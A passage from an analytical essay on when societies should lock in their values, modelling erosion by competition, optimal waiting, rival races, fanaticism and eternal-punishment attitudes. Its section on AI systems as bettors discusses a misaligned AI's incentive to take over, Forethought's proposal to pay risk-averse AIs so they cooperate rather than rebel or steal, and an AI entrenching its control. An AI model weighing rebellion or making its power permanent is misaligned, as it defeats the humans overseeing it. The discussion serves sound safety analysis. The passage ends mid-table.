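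Reliable AI would make patience easier if it worked equally well for every owner. People who love music could use AI that was as good at building factories as their rivals' AI, even if the AI didn't love music. Selection would then improve the AI workers without changing what their owners wanted. Trustworthy systems would also need less supervision, which would shrink the disadvantage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

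Some values would still put a group at a disadvantage while it was competing. A group that refused to create workers who suffer, or insisted on voting before every major decision, couldn't postpone these commitments until it had won. Patience protects people's goals for the distant future much better than it protects the limits they place on their own behavior in the meantime.

### When there is too little competition

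Hanson also worries about the opposite, that cultures will drift into dysfunction if selection is too weak. He points out that organisms age and that software, firms and legal systems seem to decay too. Assadi mentions this as a reason to fear that a world government without competitors would slowly get worse at governing.

The dreamtime may have a similar effect on beliefs. A fisherman living at subsistence can't be wrong for long about where the fish are, but most people today can hold mistaken opinions about distant events with almost no consequences for themselves. Assadi describes Canadian hunters who used divination with bones to choose where to look for caribou. This made the hunters' movements random, so the caribou couldn't learn to avoid them, even though the custom looks irrational. Where selection is weak, a society could abandon useful customs like this one or adopt harmful ones,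 and nothing would reverse the change.

Suppressing competition does have this drawback, but the farming example shows why competition isn't a reliable remedy. Selection removes customs that make a group weaker, whether or not they make its members' lives better. It can correct a false belief about fish, but it can also destroy a way of life that people prefer. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or markets, which leaves room for a compromise. Firms and politicians could still lose their positions for doing a bad job under rules that people chose, without every group having to give up whatever slowed its growth.

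### What erosion implies for lock-in

If competition erodes values, people have a reason to limit it, and they could do so without all adopting the same values. Secure borders between star systems, or an enforced ban on the most harmful ways of gaining an advantage, would let groups with different aims devote resources to those aims without losing everything to faster-growing rivals. Entrenching one ideology would also stop the competition, but it would add the risk that the ideology is wrong. The limits would have to last, because competition would resume if they lapsed. The argument therefore supports some permanence, but mainly for rules that protect people from faster-growing rivals.

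How bad erosion would be depends on both what remains and the moral view used to judge it. Suppose people end up with something like the common-sense utopia while others use the rest of the cosmos for nothing of value. This relative disempowerment would be a near-total loss on a linear view but a small loss on an easygoing view. Absolute disempowerment would be a disaster on both views, and so would a civilisation of minds that had lost consciousness.

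Erosion also lowers the chance of success needed to justify lock-in. If it cuts the open future in the earlier worked example from 0.2 to 0.05, the break-even probability falls from 21% to about 4% on the linear view, and from 98% to 55% on the exponential one. Someone with linear values might then accept lock-in with a very low chance of having chosen well, but someone with the exponential view would still need better than even odds, because the eroded future still has a value of 0.63 on that view.

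Trying to prevent erosion could make other outcomes worse. Assadi shares Caplan's fear of tyranny under a world government and suggests that coordination between several powers may be more promising. He also suspects that erosion is hard to prevent. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, people should doubt that their decisions will stop erosion.

The size of the disadvantage also determines how urgent the problem is. A century of inaction would reduce a group's share of resources from 90% to 89% if d is 0.1%, and to 77% if d is 1%.

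## When to lock in: models with learning, erosion and rivals

A group that loses influence slowly can spend decades improving its values before it makes them permanent. The break-even probabilities so far compare locking in today with never locking in, so they leave out this option. A society that can also lock in later has to weigh what it would learn by waiting against the risk of losing the chance to lock in.

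### Why irreversible choices are often worth delaying

Suppose a city can build a road through an old forest. It can't restore the forest afterwards, but if it waits, it can still build later, when it knows more about the forest's value. Economists formalised this argument for waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied it to a ring road through public forests near Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

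The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has no such value if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

In the earlier worked example, near-optimal lock-in has a value of 0.9, mistaken lock-in 0.01 and the open future 0.2. With a 30% chance of success, locking in today has an expected value of 0.277 under the linear view, compared with 0.2 for never locking in. Suppose that in fifty years an infallible test will show whether the chosen values are near-optimal. A society that waits can lock them in if they pass and stay open if they fail, which has an expected value of 0.41. The difference of 0.13 between waiting and locking in today is the quasi-option value, and it makes waiting the best choice.

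*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

Lock-in also differs from the forest example because the city can build its road whenever it likes, while a society that postpones lock-in may go extinct, lose out to faster-growing rivals or end up under someone else's permanent values.

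### Models of when to launch a dangerous technology

The closest published models mostly concern when to launch advanced AI, not when to make values permanent, but the trade-off has the same form. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity faces some risk of extinction every year until it deploys a superintelligent system. The system would end that risk if it worked, but could itself cause extinction. The longer people wait to deploy it, the safer it becomes. The best time to deploy is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportional terms, at the yearly extinction rate.

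If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the extinction rate is 0.1% a year, the best time to deploy the system is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If the yearly extinction risk never falls towards zero, humanity is certain to die out eventually without the system, so the model also implies that humanity should eventually deploy it, however dangerous it is.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once increases their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97%. When safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Bostrom finds that an early launch is favoured both when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because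 waiting achieves little.

The essay *With the future of the world in your hands* models how long to think before a bet that could determine the future. In it, thinking raises the chance of winning from 50% towards 95%, with half of the improvement in the first ten years, but every year of delay forfeits economic growth. It is best to think for three years if the economy grows by 30% a year and for one year if it grows by 100%. The size of the stake makes no difference, because a larger stake increases the benefit of thinking and the loss from delay in the same proportion.

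The essay's equation doesn't support its claim that people should think for nearly all the remaining time if growth starts at 8% and accelerates towards a singularity in 2047. With 22 years to go, the equation gives about seven years of thinking, less than the nine it gives if growth stays at 8%.

### A stopping rule for lock-in

The same method can show how long a society should wait before locking in its values. What follows is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let T be the number of years the society waits, and let its chance of choosing near-optimal values be

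p(T) = 0.8 − 0.5 × exp(−0.02T)

The chance is 30% today, 62% after fifty years and 73% after a hundred, and it never exceeds 80%. Each year there is also a chance h that the society loses the opportunity to choose, which leaves it with an outcome of value vB. As before, vH is the value of a successful lock-in and vL that of a mistaken one. The expected value of locking in at time T, if the society still can, is

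V(T) = p(T) × vH + (1 − p(T)) × vL

The probability that it still has the opportunity after T years is exp(−hT). A plan to wait T years therefore has an expected value of

W(T) = exp(−hT) × V(T) + (1 − exp(−hT)) × vB

The derivative of W(T) is exp(−hT) × [p′(T)(vH − vL) − h(V(T) − vB)], where p′(T) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. The society should therefore keep waiting while

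p′(T)(vH − vL) > h(V(T) − vB)

The left side is the expected gain from another year of learning. The right side is the chance of losing the opportunity that year, multiplied by how much the society would lose.

If success counts as 1, and mistakes and lost opportunities both count as 0, locking in today has a value of 0.30.

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity (h) | Best wait | Value of the best plan |
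|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 129 years | 0.67 |
| 0.2% | 96 years | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 57 years | 0.48 |
| 1% | 31 years | 0.39 |
| 2% | 11 years | 0.32 |
| 3.3% or more | none | 0.30 |

At a hazard of 0.2%, waiting doubles the expected value. At 2%, the society still gains by waiting eleven years, but only slightly.

These waits are much shorter than some supporters of a long reflection have in mind. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists proposals ranging from centuries to millions of years. A society with a hazard of 0.2% a year would have less than one chance in 400 million of keeping its opportunity for ten thousand years. To keep it for a million years, it would need a hazard as low as the failure rate of a million-year lock-in. Anyone who thinks a million-year reflection is feasible must therefore think institutions can be extremely stable without fixing their values.

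### How curvature changes the wait

Dividing both sides of the rule by vH − vL shows where the shape of the value function matters. The society should wait while

p′(T) > h × (p(T) − b), where b = (vB − vL) / (vH − vL)

This b is the earlier break-even probability, with the lost opportunity replacing the open future. The value function affects the timing only through b. If losing the opportunity is exactly as bad as a mistaken lock-in, b is 0 and curvature doesn't affect the wait. Binder's rule has this form. In the thinking essay's rule, b is 0.5 because losing the bet is as bad as winning it is good.

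Curvature matters a lot when the two bad outcomes differ. Suppose success produces 0.9, a mistaken lock-in produces 0.15 under a decent ideology, and losing the opportunity is terrible and leaves only 0.01. On the linear view, v = x, acting at once is better only if the hazard is above 2.1%, while on the concave view, v = 1 − exp(−20x), the threshold is just 0.06%. On the concave view, a decent ideology is nearly as good as the best future, so the main aim is to avoid the terrible outcome, which every year of delay risks.

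The second case swaps the two outcomes, so a mistaken lock-in is terrible and losing the opportunity leads to something decent. The table compares the two cases.

| | Linear: act at once above | Linear: best wait at h = 0.2% | Concave: act at once above | Concave: best wait at h = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake 0.15, lost opportunity 0.01 | 2.1% | 86 years | 0.06% | none |
| Mistake 0.01, lost opportunity 0.15 | 7.0% | 107 years | never | never locks in |

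In the swapped case, b is 0.94 on the concave view, so lock-in is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 94%. That chance never exceeds 80%, so someone with this view should never attempt it. Binder's conclusion that humanity must eventually take the gamble therefore depends on the alternative being a disaster.

At this hazard, waiting roughly a century is best in both cases if value is linear. If value is concave, it is best to act at once in one case and never to act in the other. Bostrom reports a milder effect, in which people should generally wait longer before launching superintelligence if each further year of life adds less value than the last. They should wait because, in his model, the launch risks the years they already expect to live. But concavity favours acting sooner where delay is the greater threat to a decent outcome.

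### When nobody knows the hazard

Estimates of the yearly danger vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the extinction risk from sources such as natural disasters at 0.003% a year. It concludes that if this were the only risk besides AI, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much added danger. But it adds that other new technologies may be as dangerous as AI, in which case delay could increase the total risk. In the illustration, the best wait would be about 300 years at a hazard of 0.003%, compared with 129 years at Binder's 0.1%. Neither figure includes the chance that a rival locks in its own values first.

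Averaging over possible hazards gives the wrong waiting time. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% or 4%, an average of 2.1%. If the society treated 2.1% as the true figure, it would wait ten years. But the longer it goes without losing the opportunity, the more likely the hazard is to be 0.2%. The best wait is therefore about 22 years, with an expected value of 0.33.

The society would do much better if it could learn its hazard immediately. It would then wait 96 years if the hazard was 0.2% and act at once if it was 4%, for an average value of 0.45. Research into how quickly the opportunity could disappear may therefore be worth more than carefully choosing a date without that research.

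The hazard also depends on whose opportunity is at stake. Binder notes that a government that cares mainly about its own survival faces more danger than humanity as a whole, so it will accept a riskier launch. In his example, raising the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 1% raises the acceptable launch risk from about 1% to about 9%. A ruler who cares about the outcome only if he lives to see it must add his own yearly chance of dying to the hazard. If he has forty years left on average, his total hazard is about 2.7% and his best wait in the illustration falls from 96 years to four. If he has ten years left, he should act at once.

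This can also make safety research backfire. Binder notes that a new safety technique may reduce a system's risk enough for a selfish actor to launch it, but not enough for the launch to be good for humanity. Better tools for preserving values could likewise lead an ageing ruler to lock in his values before he had examined them.

### Rivals who hurry

Groups that hurry to lock in their own values make waiting more dangerous for everyone else. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% if nobody hurries, and each rival that hurries adds one percentage point. One such rival reduces the best wait from 96 years to 26, two reduce it to nine, and with four there is no reason to wait. A group that responds by hurrying adds to the hazard the others face, so a race can start even if every group would prefer a century of reflection.

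*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a similar problem in which two firms develop a technology that could destroy them both. Up to a certain level of technology, the profit from advancing outweighs the added risk, so each firm continues whatever the other does. Beyond that level, each would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone.

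When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they may both race until disaster is certain. Distrust makes this worse in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. The race always ends in disaster when trust is low, and may either stop immediately or end in disaster when trust is moderate. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm may then keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops first.

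Their model shows why groups may fail to wait even when they all want to, but it doesn't show how long they should wait, because the firms in it learn nothing by waiting. A disaster in the model is also equally bad for both firms. But in a race to lock in values, the winner gets what it wants, and how much the loser should mind depends on how good the winner's values are.

The quality of the rival's values makes a large difference to the timing. Suppose they have the same 30% chance of being near-optimal as the group's own values do today. The group should then never lock in immediately, however fast the rival moves, and even with a hazard of 5% its best wait is 17 years. Losing the race would be no worse than locking in now, and if the rival doesn't act first, the group can learn more. A fast rival is therefore a good reason to hurry only if the group expects the rival's values to be worse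 than its own.

A group that expects this can't wait long on its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country's closest rival in AI would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the illustration, a year of learning would raise the chance of choosing well from 30% to only 31%, or to 39% if AI made moral learning ten times faster. Waiting longer would require an agreement or some other way to stop rivals from overtaking in the meantime.

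Enforcing such a wait has its own dangers. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could push the work into secret programmes, or require controls so strong that the world became more totalitarian. A temporary pause could also become permanent without a formal decision. A society that built powerful institutions to protect its period of reflection might lock in the values of whoever ran them.

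### Whether later choosers would use the option well

The curve for p(T) assumes that whoever makes the later choice will care about getting it right. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises this assumption in a debate about extinction. It responds to the argument that humanity should ensure its survival because later generations can end civilisation if it does more harm than good. People in the worst futures, the essay replies, would probably lack the power or the motivation to do this. It quotes Lukas Gloor's point that if careful altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

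The same objection applies to postponing lock-in. Suppose that after 96 years, with a hazard of 0.2%, those in power are either well-intentioned, with the 73% chance of success that the curve gives, or indifferent to morality, with a 5% chance of success. Waiting is then better than acting today only if they are at least 46% likely to be well-intentioned. People who doubt that the likelihood is this high have a reason to act sooner, but also a reason to improve how later leaders gain power, which might be less risky than locking in values.

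Learning could also change the standards by which people judge success. A reader commenting on the essay argues that option value is most reliable when the same person keeps the option, and that even then the person may become selfish or lose their ideals. If there is a 1% chance each year that the choosers' standards change for the worse, this affects the timing in the same way as a hurried rival and reduces the best wait to 26 years. But a change that looks like corruption today might be moral progress, and someone who counted every change of values as a loss would see no point in moral learning.

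Overconfidence also distorts the timing. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of choosing well but believes it is already 75%. If they expect the same ceiling of 80% and the same speed of learning, they will act at once whenever the hazard is above 0.13%. At a hazard of 0.2%, they lose half of the expected value they could have had by waiting. Under this rule, people who believe they have little left to learn act sooner, whether or not they are right.

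### Which conclusions survive different numbers

Nobody can measure how fast a society's chance of choosing well is rising, since nobody knows which values are near-optimal. Even the more practical models have this problem. Gan considers a regulator who promises to limit both the monthly danger from AI and the delay to its development. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months before the regulator's deadline. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity. Bostrom's model also includes safety tests, which allow an early launch if a system keeps passing them, but there is no comparable test for values.

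One result requires no learning curve. If a mistake and a lost opportunity are equally bad, waiting T years is better than acting now whenever the chance of success afterwards is greater than today's chance multiplied by exp(hT). Starting from 30%, the society needs the following chances:

| Hazard | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| 1% | 39% | 49% | 82% |
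| 2% | 49% | 82% | impossible |

If the hazard is 0.2%, a fifty-year wait is worthwhile even if the society learns very little. At 2%, only an extraordinary improvement in moral knowledge would justify the same wait. People can use these figures to judge a proposed delay without agreeing on the exact course of moral progress.

The exact date also matters less than a good estimate of the hazard. At a hazard of 0.2%, waiting 50 or 150 years instead of 96 reduces the expected value from 0.60 to about 0.56 or 0.57. A society that misjudges the hazard tenfold loses much more. It gets 0.11 instead of 0.32 if it waits 96 years when the hazard is really 2%, and 0.39 instead of 0.60 if it waits eleven years when the hazard is really 0.2%.

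Slower learning lengthens the best wait up to a point and then eliminates it, as Bostrom also found. With a hazard of 0.2%, the best wait is 21 years if learning is ten times as fast as in the illustration, and 157 years if it is a quarter as fast. If it is a twentieth as fast, the society should act at once.

The stopping rule can fail if learning comes in bursts, because it is based only on the next year. Suppose the hazard is 2% and people will learn nothing for ten years, after which AI makes moral learning ten times as fast as in the illustration. Under the rule, the society would lock in today, for a value of 0.30, but waiting about twenty years would be worth 0.49. Before acting on the rule, a society has to consider whether much better ways of learning are coming.

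If AI multiplies both the learning rate and the hazard by ten, the best wait becomes ten times shorter but the value of the best plan stays the same, because that value depends on their ratio. Halving the hazard therefore adds as much value as doubling the learning rate. Either change can matter far more than good timing. A society with a hazard of 2% gains only 0.02 by waiting eleven years instead of acting today. If it could reduce the hazard to 0.2% without locking in its values, it would gain 0.30.

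## Why believers in unbounded stakes seek permanence

So far, the bettor has been a society that weighs the odds and then decides. In practice, particular groups would decide whether to attempt a lock-in, and they differ in what they value, how sure they are and what they are willing to do. Finnveden and colleagues argue that securing stability is critical for groups whose values are linear in resources and who don't discount the future. Such a group values a galaxy used well in a billion years as much as one used well today, so nearly everything it cares about lies in the distant future, and it will get almost none of that if it loses power early.

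### What different groups would pay for stability

Suppose a group controls the world's resources and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing them for good, so that it keeps them for about 1,000 years on average. It could cut the yearly chance to one in a million, and extend the average to a million years, by spending part of its resources on loyal AI systems, backups and surveillance. The table shows the largest share of its resources the group would give up every year for this reduction in risk. "Satiable" here means that each year's value is 1 − exp(−20x), where x is the share of resources left to spend on what the group cares about. The numbers are illustrative.

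| | Discounts the future by 3% a year | Doesn't discount the future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 3% | 99.9% |
| Satiable | 83% | 99.995% |

A ruler with linear values who cares mainly about the next few decades would give up few resources for permanence, because he will probably stay in power that long anyway and every resource he gives up is a loss to him. If he doesn't discount the future, he would give up almost everything. Groups with satiable values would give up even more, since losing resources has little effect on what they care about.

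People who don't believe in unbounded stakes can therefore also want to keep power for a very long time, but they are less likely to want to take it from everyone else. Suppose a group securely holds a fifth of all resources and could gamble them on winning the rest. With linear values it would accept any chance of success above 20%, but with the satiable values in the table it would need a chance above 98%. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, suggests that most people would be happy with a galaxy or two for selfish purposes. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would see leaving the other galaxies empty as an enormous waste.

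### Stakes, certainty and means

People often run together three things that can occur separately: a belief in unbounded stakes, dogmatic certainty, and a willingness to use any means.

Someone who is certain of their values doesn't see lock-in as a bet. In the earlier example, lock-in needed a 21% chance of success under the linear view and a 98% chance under the exponential one. They put the chance at 100%, above both thresholds, so the shape of their value function doesn't affect their decision. Like the overconfident person in the earlier timing example, they also see little reason to wait.

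When the stakes are unbounded and there is real doubt about which values to lock in, it is usually better to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay uses up one ten-millionth of that time, while raising the chance of choosing well by one percentage point is worth roughly 1% of all the value at stake. The main reason to hurry is the risk, discussed earlier, of losing the opportunity to lock values in.

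A willingness to use any means requires neither of the other two. Althaus and colleagues count King Leopold's rule in the Congo among the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and its main motive was greed. Strong convictions don't require violence either. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. A monastic order might have no doubts and want only to be left alone.

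### The record of ideological fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary, including brutal violence. This is unrelated to the Pascalian fanaticism discussed earlier. They consider ideological fanaticism most dangerous when all three traits are present. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" without absolute certainty, for example, could still change his mind.

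They suggest that fanaticism may produce insatiable ambition, because no victory seems total enough to a fanatic. Most other people compromise, do what is convenient and are happy to trade. Their definition of fanaticism does not include belief in unbounded stakes.

They examined mass killings since 1800 to judge how much harm fanaticism has done. They found 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths each, totaling 266 million deaths. The ten worst events account for 181 million of these, or 68%, and the essay names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them. The other two are Leopold's Congo and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states. They attribute 69% of all deaths from mass violence to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones, which leaves 15% in neither group. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

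These figures depend on many judgement calls. Althaus and colleagues did the classification themselves and say that they aren't historians. They counted the Second World War as three events, although counting it as one would also have been reasonable. Because they started in 1800, they left out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. They also excluded accidental famines, although people who are confident in an ideology can cause deaths they didn't intend, as in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. "Major driver" is a loose category, since it covers any event for which fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes.

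Althaus and colleagues are confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence, however borderline cases are classified. That seems likely, given how many of the deaths occurred under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. But the data cover only atrocities and their causes, so they can't show how often fanatical movements lead to atrocities. Althaus and colleagues roughly estimate that 500 million to a billion people alive today hold fanatical views, and almost none of them will take part in a mass killing.

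Some readers of the essay objected that confident liberal and technocratic worldviews also do harm. One example was the massacre of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting itself as a defender of freedom. The essay's defenders answered that fanatical anti-communism drove this policy, that the policy violated liberal principles, and that those principles also gave people the means to expose and condemn it. Critics found this answer too convenient because it treats the crimes of liberal states as lapses and those of communist states as products of their ideology.

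The objection matters more for lock-in than for the history of atrocities. A lock-in requires only people who are sure enough of their values to make them permanent, and they need not hate anyone. Well-meaning officials who calmly agreed with one another would not count as fanatical under the essay's definition, but they could still entrench a serious moral error.

Althaus and colleagues think fanatics are more likely to lose the struggle for long-term influence than to win it. The three states they consider clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce about 0.5% of world output, while liberal democracies produce about 75%. Dogmatism also leads to mistakes. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". But fanatics are more willing to seize power by force, and most of those who have ruled a country came to power through a coup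 or a revolution.

They also describe an outcome between victory and defeat, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe because nobody can or will dislodge them. Even 1% of the universe could contain an astronomical amount of suffering. On views that count goods and bads separately, that suffering alone could stop the future from being mostly great.

### A survey on eternal punishment

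If values are to last for millions of years, it matters what people would want done forever. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme and endless punishment, and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

One question asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Many participants gave inconsistent answers, so the researchers counted only those who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this.

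In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants passed this test, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two other wordings gave similar or slightly lower figures. When participants were asked whether they personally would create a system of eternal pain, the ranges were 7–11% and 16–23%. The differences between countries don't simply follow religion, since most Chinese participants were atheists or agnostics, and Pakistan's results were close to the United Kingdom's.

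The exact percentages aren't very reliable. The researchers dropped almost two-thirds of their participants, and the rest came from online panels that don't represent their countries. If those remaining were spread evenly across countries, each country had about 180, so chance alone could move a figure of 12% by about five percentage points either way. Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and paid participants often click through surveys quickly. The wording also makes agreement easier, because it doesn't specify who the "evil" people are. Someone who agrees may be expressing anger at murderers without intending to build anything.

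Even if the true figure were a tenth of what the survey found, more than one adult in a hundred would hold this view. Support for creating hell also correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the people most inclined to impose their values may be unusually likely to want terrible things. If such people locked in their values, the outcome could fall well below zero on the achievement scale.

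More time to think might not change their minds. Althaus's earlier sketch, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, points out that fanatical ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubt as evil. The later essay applies this to proposals for AI that does what its users would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, so an AI that acted on this wish could make him more fanatical.

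### How certainty selects who acts

Suppose 100 groups could each attempt a lock-in. Ten are certain that their values are near-optimal but are right only 5% of the time. The other 90 put their chance at 30% and are right 30% of the time. If groups act only when their estimate is above 41%, the break-even probability under the square-root view in the earlier example, then only the ten certain groups act. Each has a 5% chance of being right, compared with 27.5% for a group picked at random from all 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many groups of each kind there are or how often they are right.

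All 100 groups correctly applied the same rule, given their beliefs. The harm comes from letting groups assess themselves. With a 5% chance of success, lock-in has an expected value of 0.05 under the linear view, compared with 0.2 for the open future.

Under the linear view, the threshold drops to 21%, so all 100 groups want to act, and the average attempt is worthwhile. But they are now rivals, and the certain groups are likely to move faster because they have no reason to hesitate. If each certain group is about five times as likely as each doubtful one to lock in its values first, the average chance of success falls below 21% again.

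Time makes the problem worse. If the doubtful groups learn at the rate assumed in the earlier model of waiting, their chance of choosing well reaches 41% after about twelve years. The certain groups learn nothing, but they can act during those twelve years while the doubtful groups wait.

Honest mistakes produce a milder version of this effect, even without fanaticism. Suppose every group has a 30% chance of being right, but their estimates of that chance are scattered around 30% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. About 16 groups in 100 would then estimate it at more than 41%. Those groups' average estimate would be 47%, although their actual chance would still be 30%.

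The effect depends on confidence being a poor guide to accuracy. If the most confident groups were confident because they had thought longest, they might be right 60% of the time, and it would make sense to let them decide. But fanatics' record on questions of fact is evidence that confidence is a poor guide. In 2014, for example, ISIS had a budget of perhaps $2 billion and went to war against a coalition supported by the United States, whose military budget was hundreds of billions. Confidence about values is harder to check, because winning or losing a war doesn't show whose values were right.

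A group that understands the selection effect can partly correct for it, though the groups that most need to are the least likely to do so. A group should treat it as a warning if it is much more confident than most others who have studied the same question.

### The charge against longtermism

Much of the writing on lock-in comes from longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Critics charge that longtermism is itself an ideology of unbounded stakes. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so on a linear view, raising the chance of a near-best future by one in a billion would be worth as much as ten trillion star systems used as well as possible. Any harm to people alive today looks negligible by comparison. Critics think longtermism supplies a utopian vision that justifies extreme measures in the present, which Althaus's earlier sketch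 lists among the typical features of fanatical ideologies.

Its defenders reply that caring more when more is at stake is part of taking morality seriously. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics are dangerous because they lack humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree with them, and limits on what they will do. Leading longtermists advise against certainty, as in MacAskill's warning against committing to a particular vision of the future and the proposal for a long reflection.

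The reply is right that unbounded stakes combined with doubt favour patience. But longtermists need reasons other than the size of the stakes for their doubt and their moral limits, and those reasons could fail under pressure. If they came to believe that a rival with terrible values was about to win, the same enormous stakes would favour acting first, perhaps by means they would otherwise reject.

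The debate over who should take part in a long reflection shows how this might happen. Althaus and colleagues doubt that the arguments for giving every living person an equal say extend to fanatics, who might block compromise and try to end the reflection early. They suggest that a system could include diverse voices while restricting what anyone may bring about. They also warn against trying to disempower fanatics whatever the consequences, since that would itself risk war. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a fanatic, and a group confident in its own reasonableness could use that power to exclude its opponents.

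### AI systems as the party that bets

An AI system with goals of its own could face the same choice. If it wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, its values would be linear in resources, and it would have a strong reason to take over the world and make its goal permanent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that developers train AI systems to have diminishing utility in resources, so that they prefer a modest sure payment to a gamble on taking over.

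If developers will modify or shut down a misaligned AI as soon as it pursues its real goal, it has nothing to lose by rebelling. Paying it for its work, and letting it spend the money more or less as it likes, gives it something to lose. But small payments are enough only if the AI values each additional dollar less than the last.

Such a system would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under the utility function in Forethought's earlier example, 1 − exp(−0.01w), the sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. A system with linear utility would take the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. The $394 payment from that example comes to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum because developers may misjudge how cautious a system is and because AI systems may deserve fair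 treatment.

The offer works as long as the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI sure of keeping $800 would have a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%.

Too much risk aversion could lead an AI to steal rather than cooperate. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. Under the example function, cooperating has a utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the AI would cooperate. If it were ten times as risk-averse, cooperating would have a utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it would steal. There is more room for error in the other direction. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the example would cooperate for about $3.9 million, which its developers could afford if its work were valuable enough.

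Developers could also find out what an AI wants by giving it money and watching how it spends it. If it bought paperclips, they would learn that it was misaligned before it became powerful enough to be a serious threat, and they could then pay it to help with safety research.

Forethought accepts that the plan would fail with an AI so powerful that it was almost certain to succeed in a takeover. It hopes that weaker systems will come first and help people align the stronger ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the plan could remove useful warnings, because AI systems would stay quiet until nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide similar evidence without the damage. Sceptics doubt that a laboratory demonstration would alarm governments as much as a failed takeover. They may be right, but relying on failed takeovers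 for warnings means accepting the risk that one succeeds.

A more basic objection is that developers who can't control an AI's goals may not be able to control its attitude to risk either. Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to train, because the AI can want almost anything as long as it values each extra dollar less than the last, and because trainers can calculate exactly which gamble it should choose. But trainers can't safely offer an AI real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from gambles over hundreds of dollars would have to carry over to a prize unlike anything in its training. Forethought suggests training systems on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones.

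Risk aversion could give an AI a reason to rebel. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was this cautious about it, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without limits. A cautious AI might also want to take over to make the future more predictable, but Forethought calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive.

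Forethought thinks that risk aversion probably largely explains why people so rarely try to take over the world. It does less to make those who already have power give it up. In the table at the start of this section, the groups with satiable values would sacrifice the most to keep what they had. An AI with the same kind of values that had already gained control would have the same reason to make its position permanent.

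## Arrangements between full lock-in and an open future

A society has many options between one permanent ideology and no permanence at all, though a group that fears losing everything may try to make everything permanent. A society could fix a few things and leave the rest to later generations. The table lists four ways to do this, which people could combine.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What can still change |
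|---|---|---|
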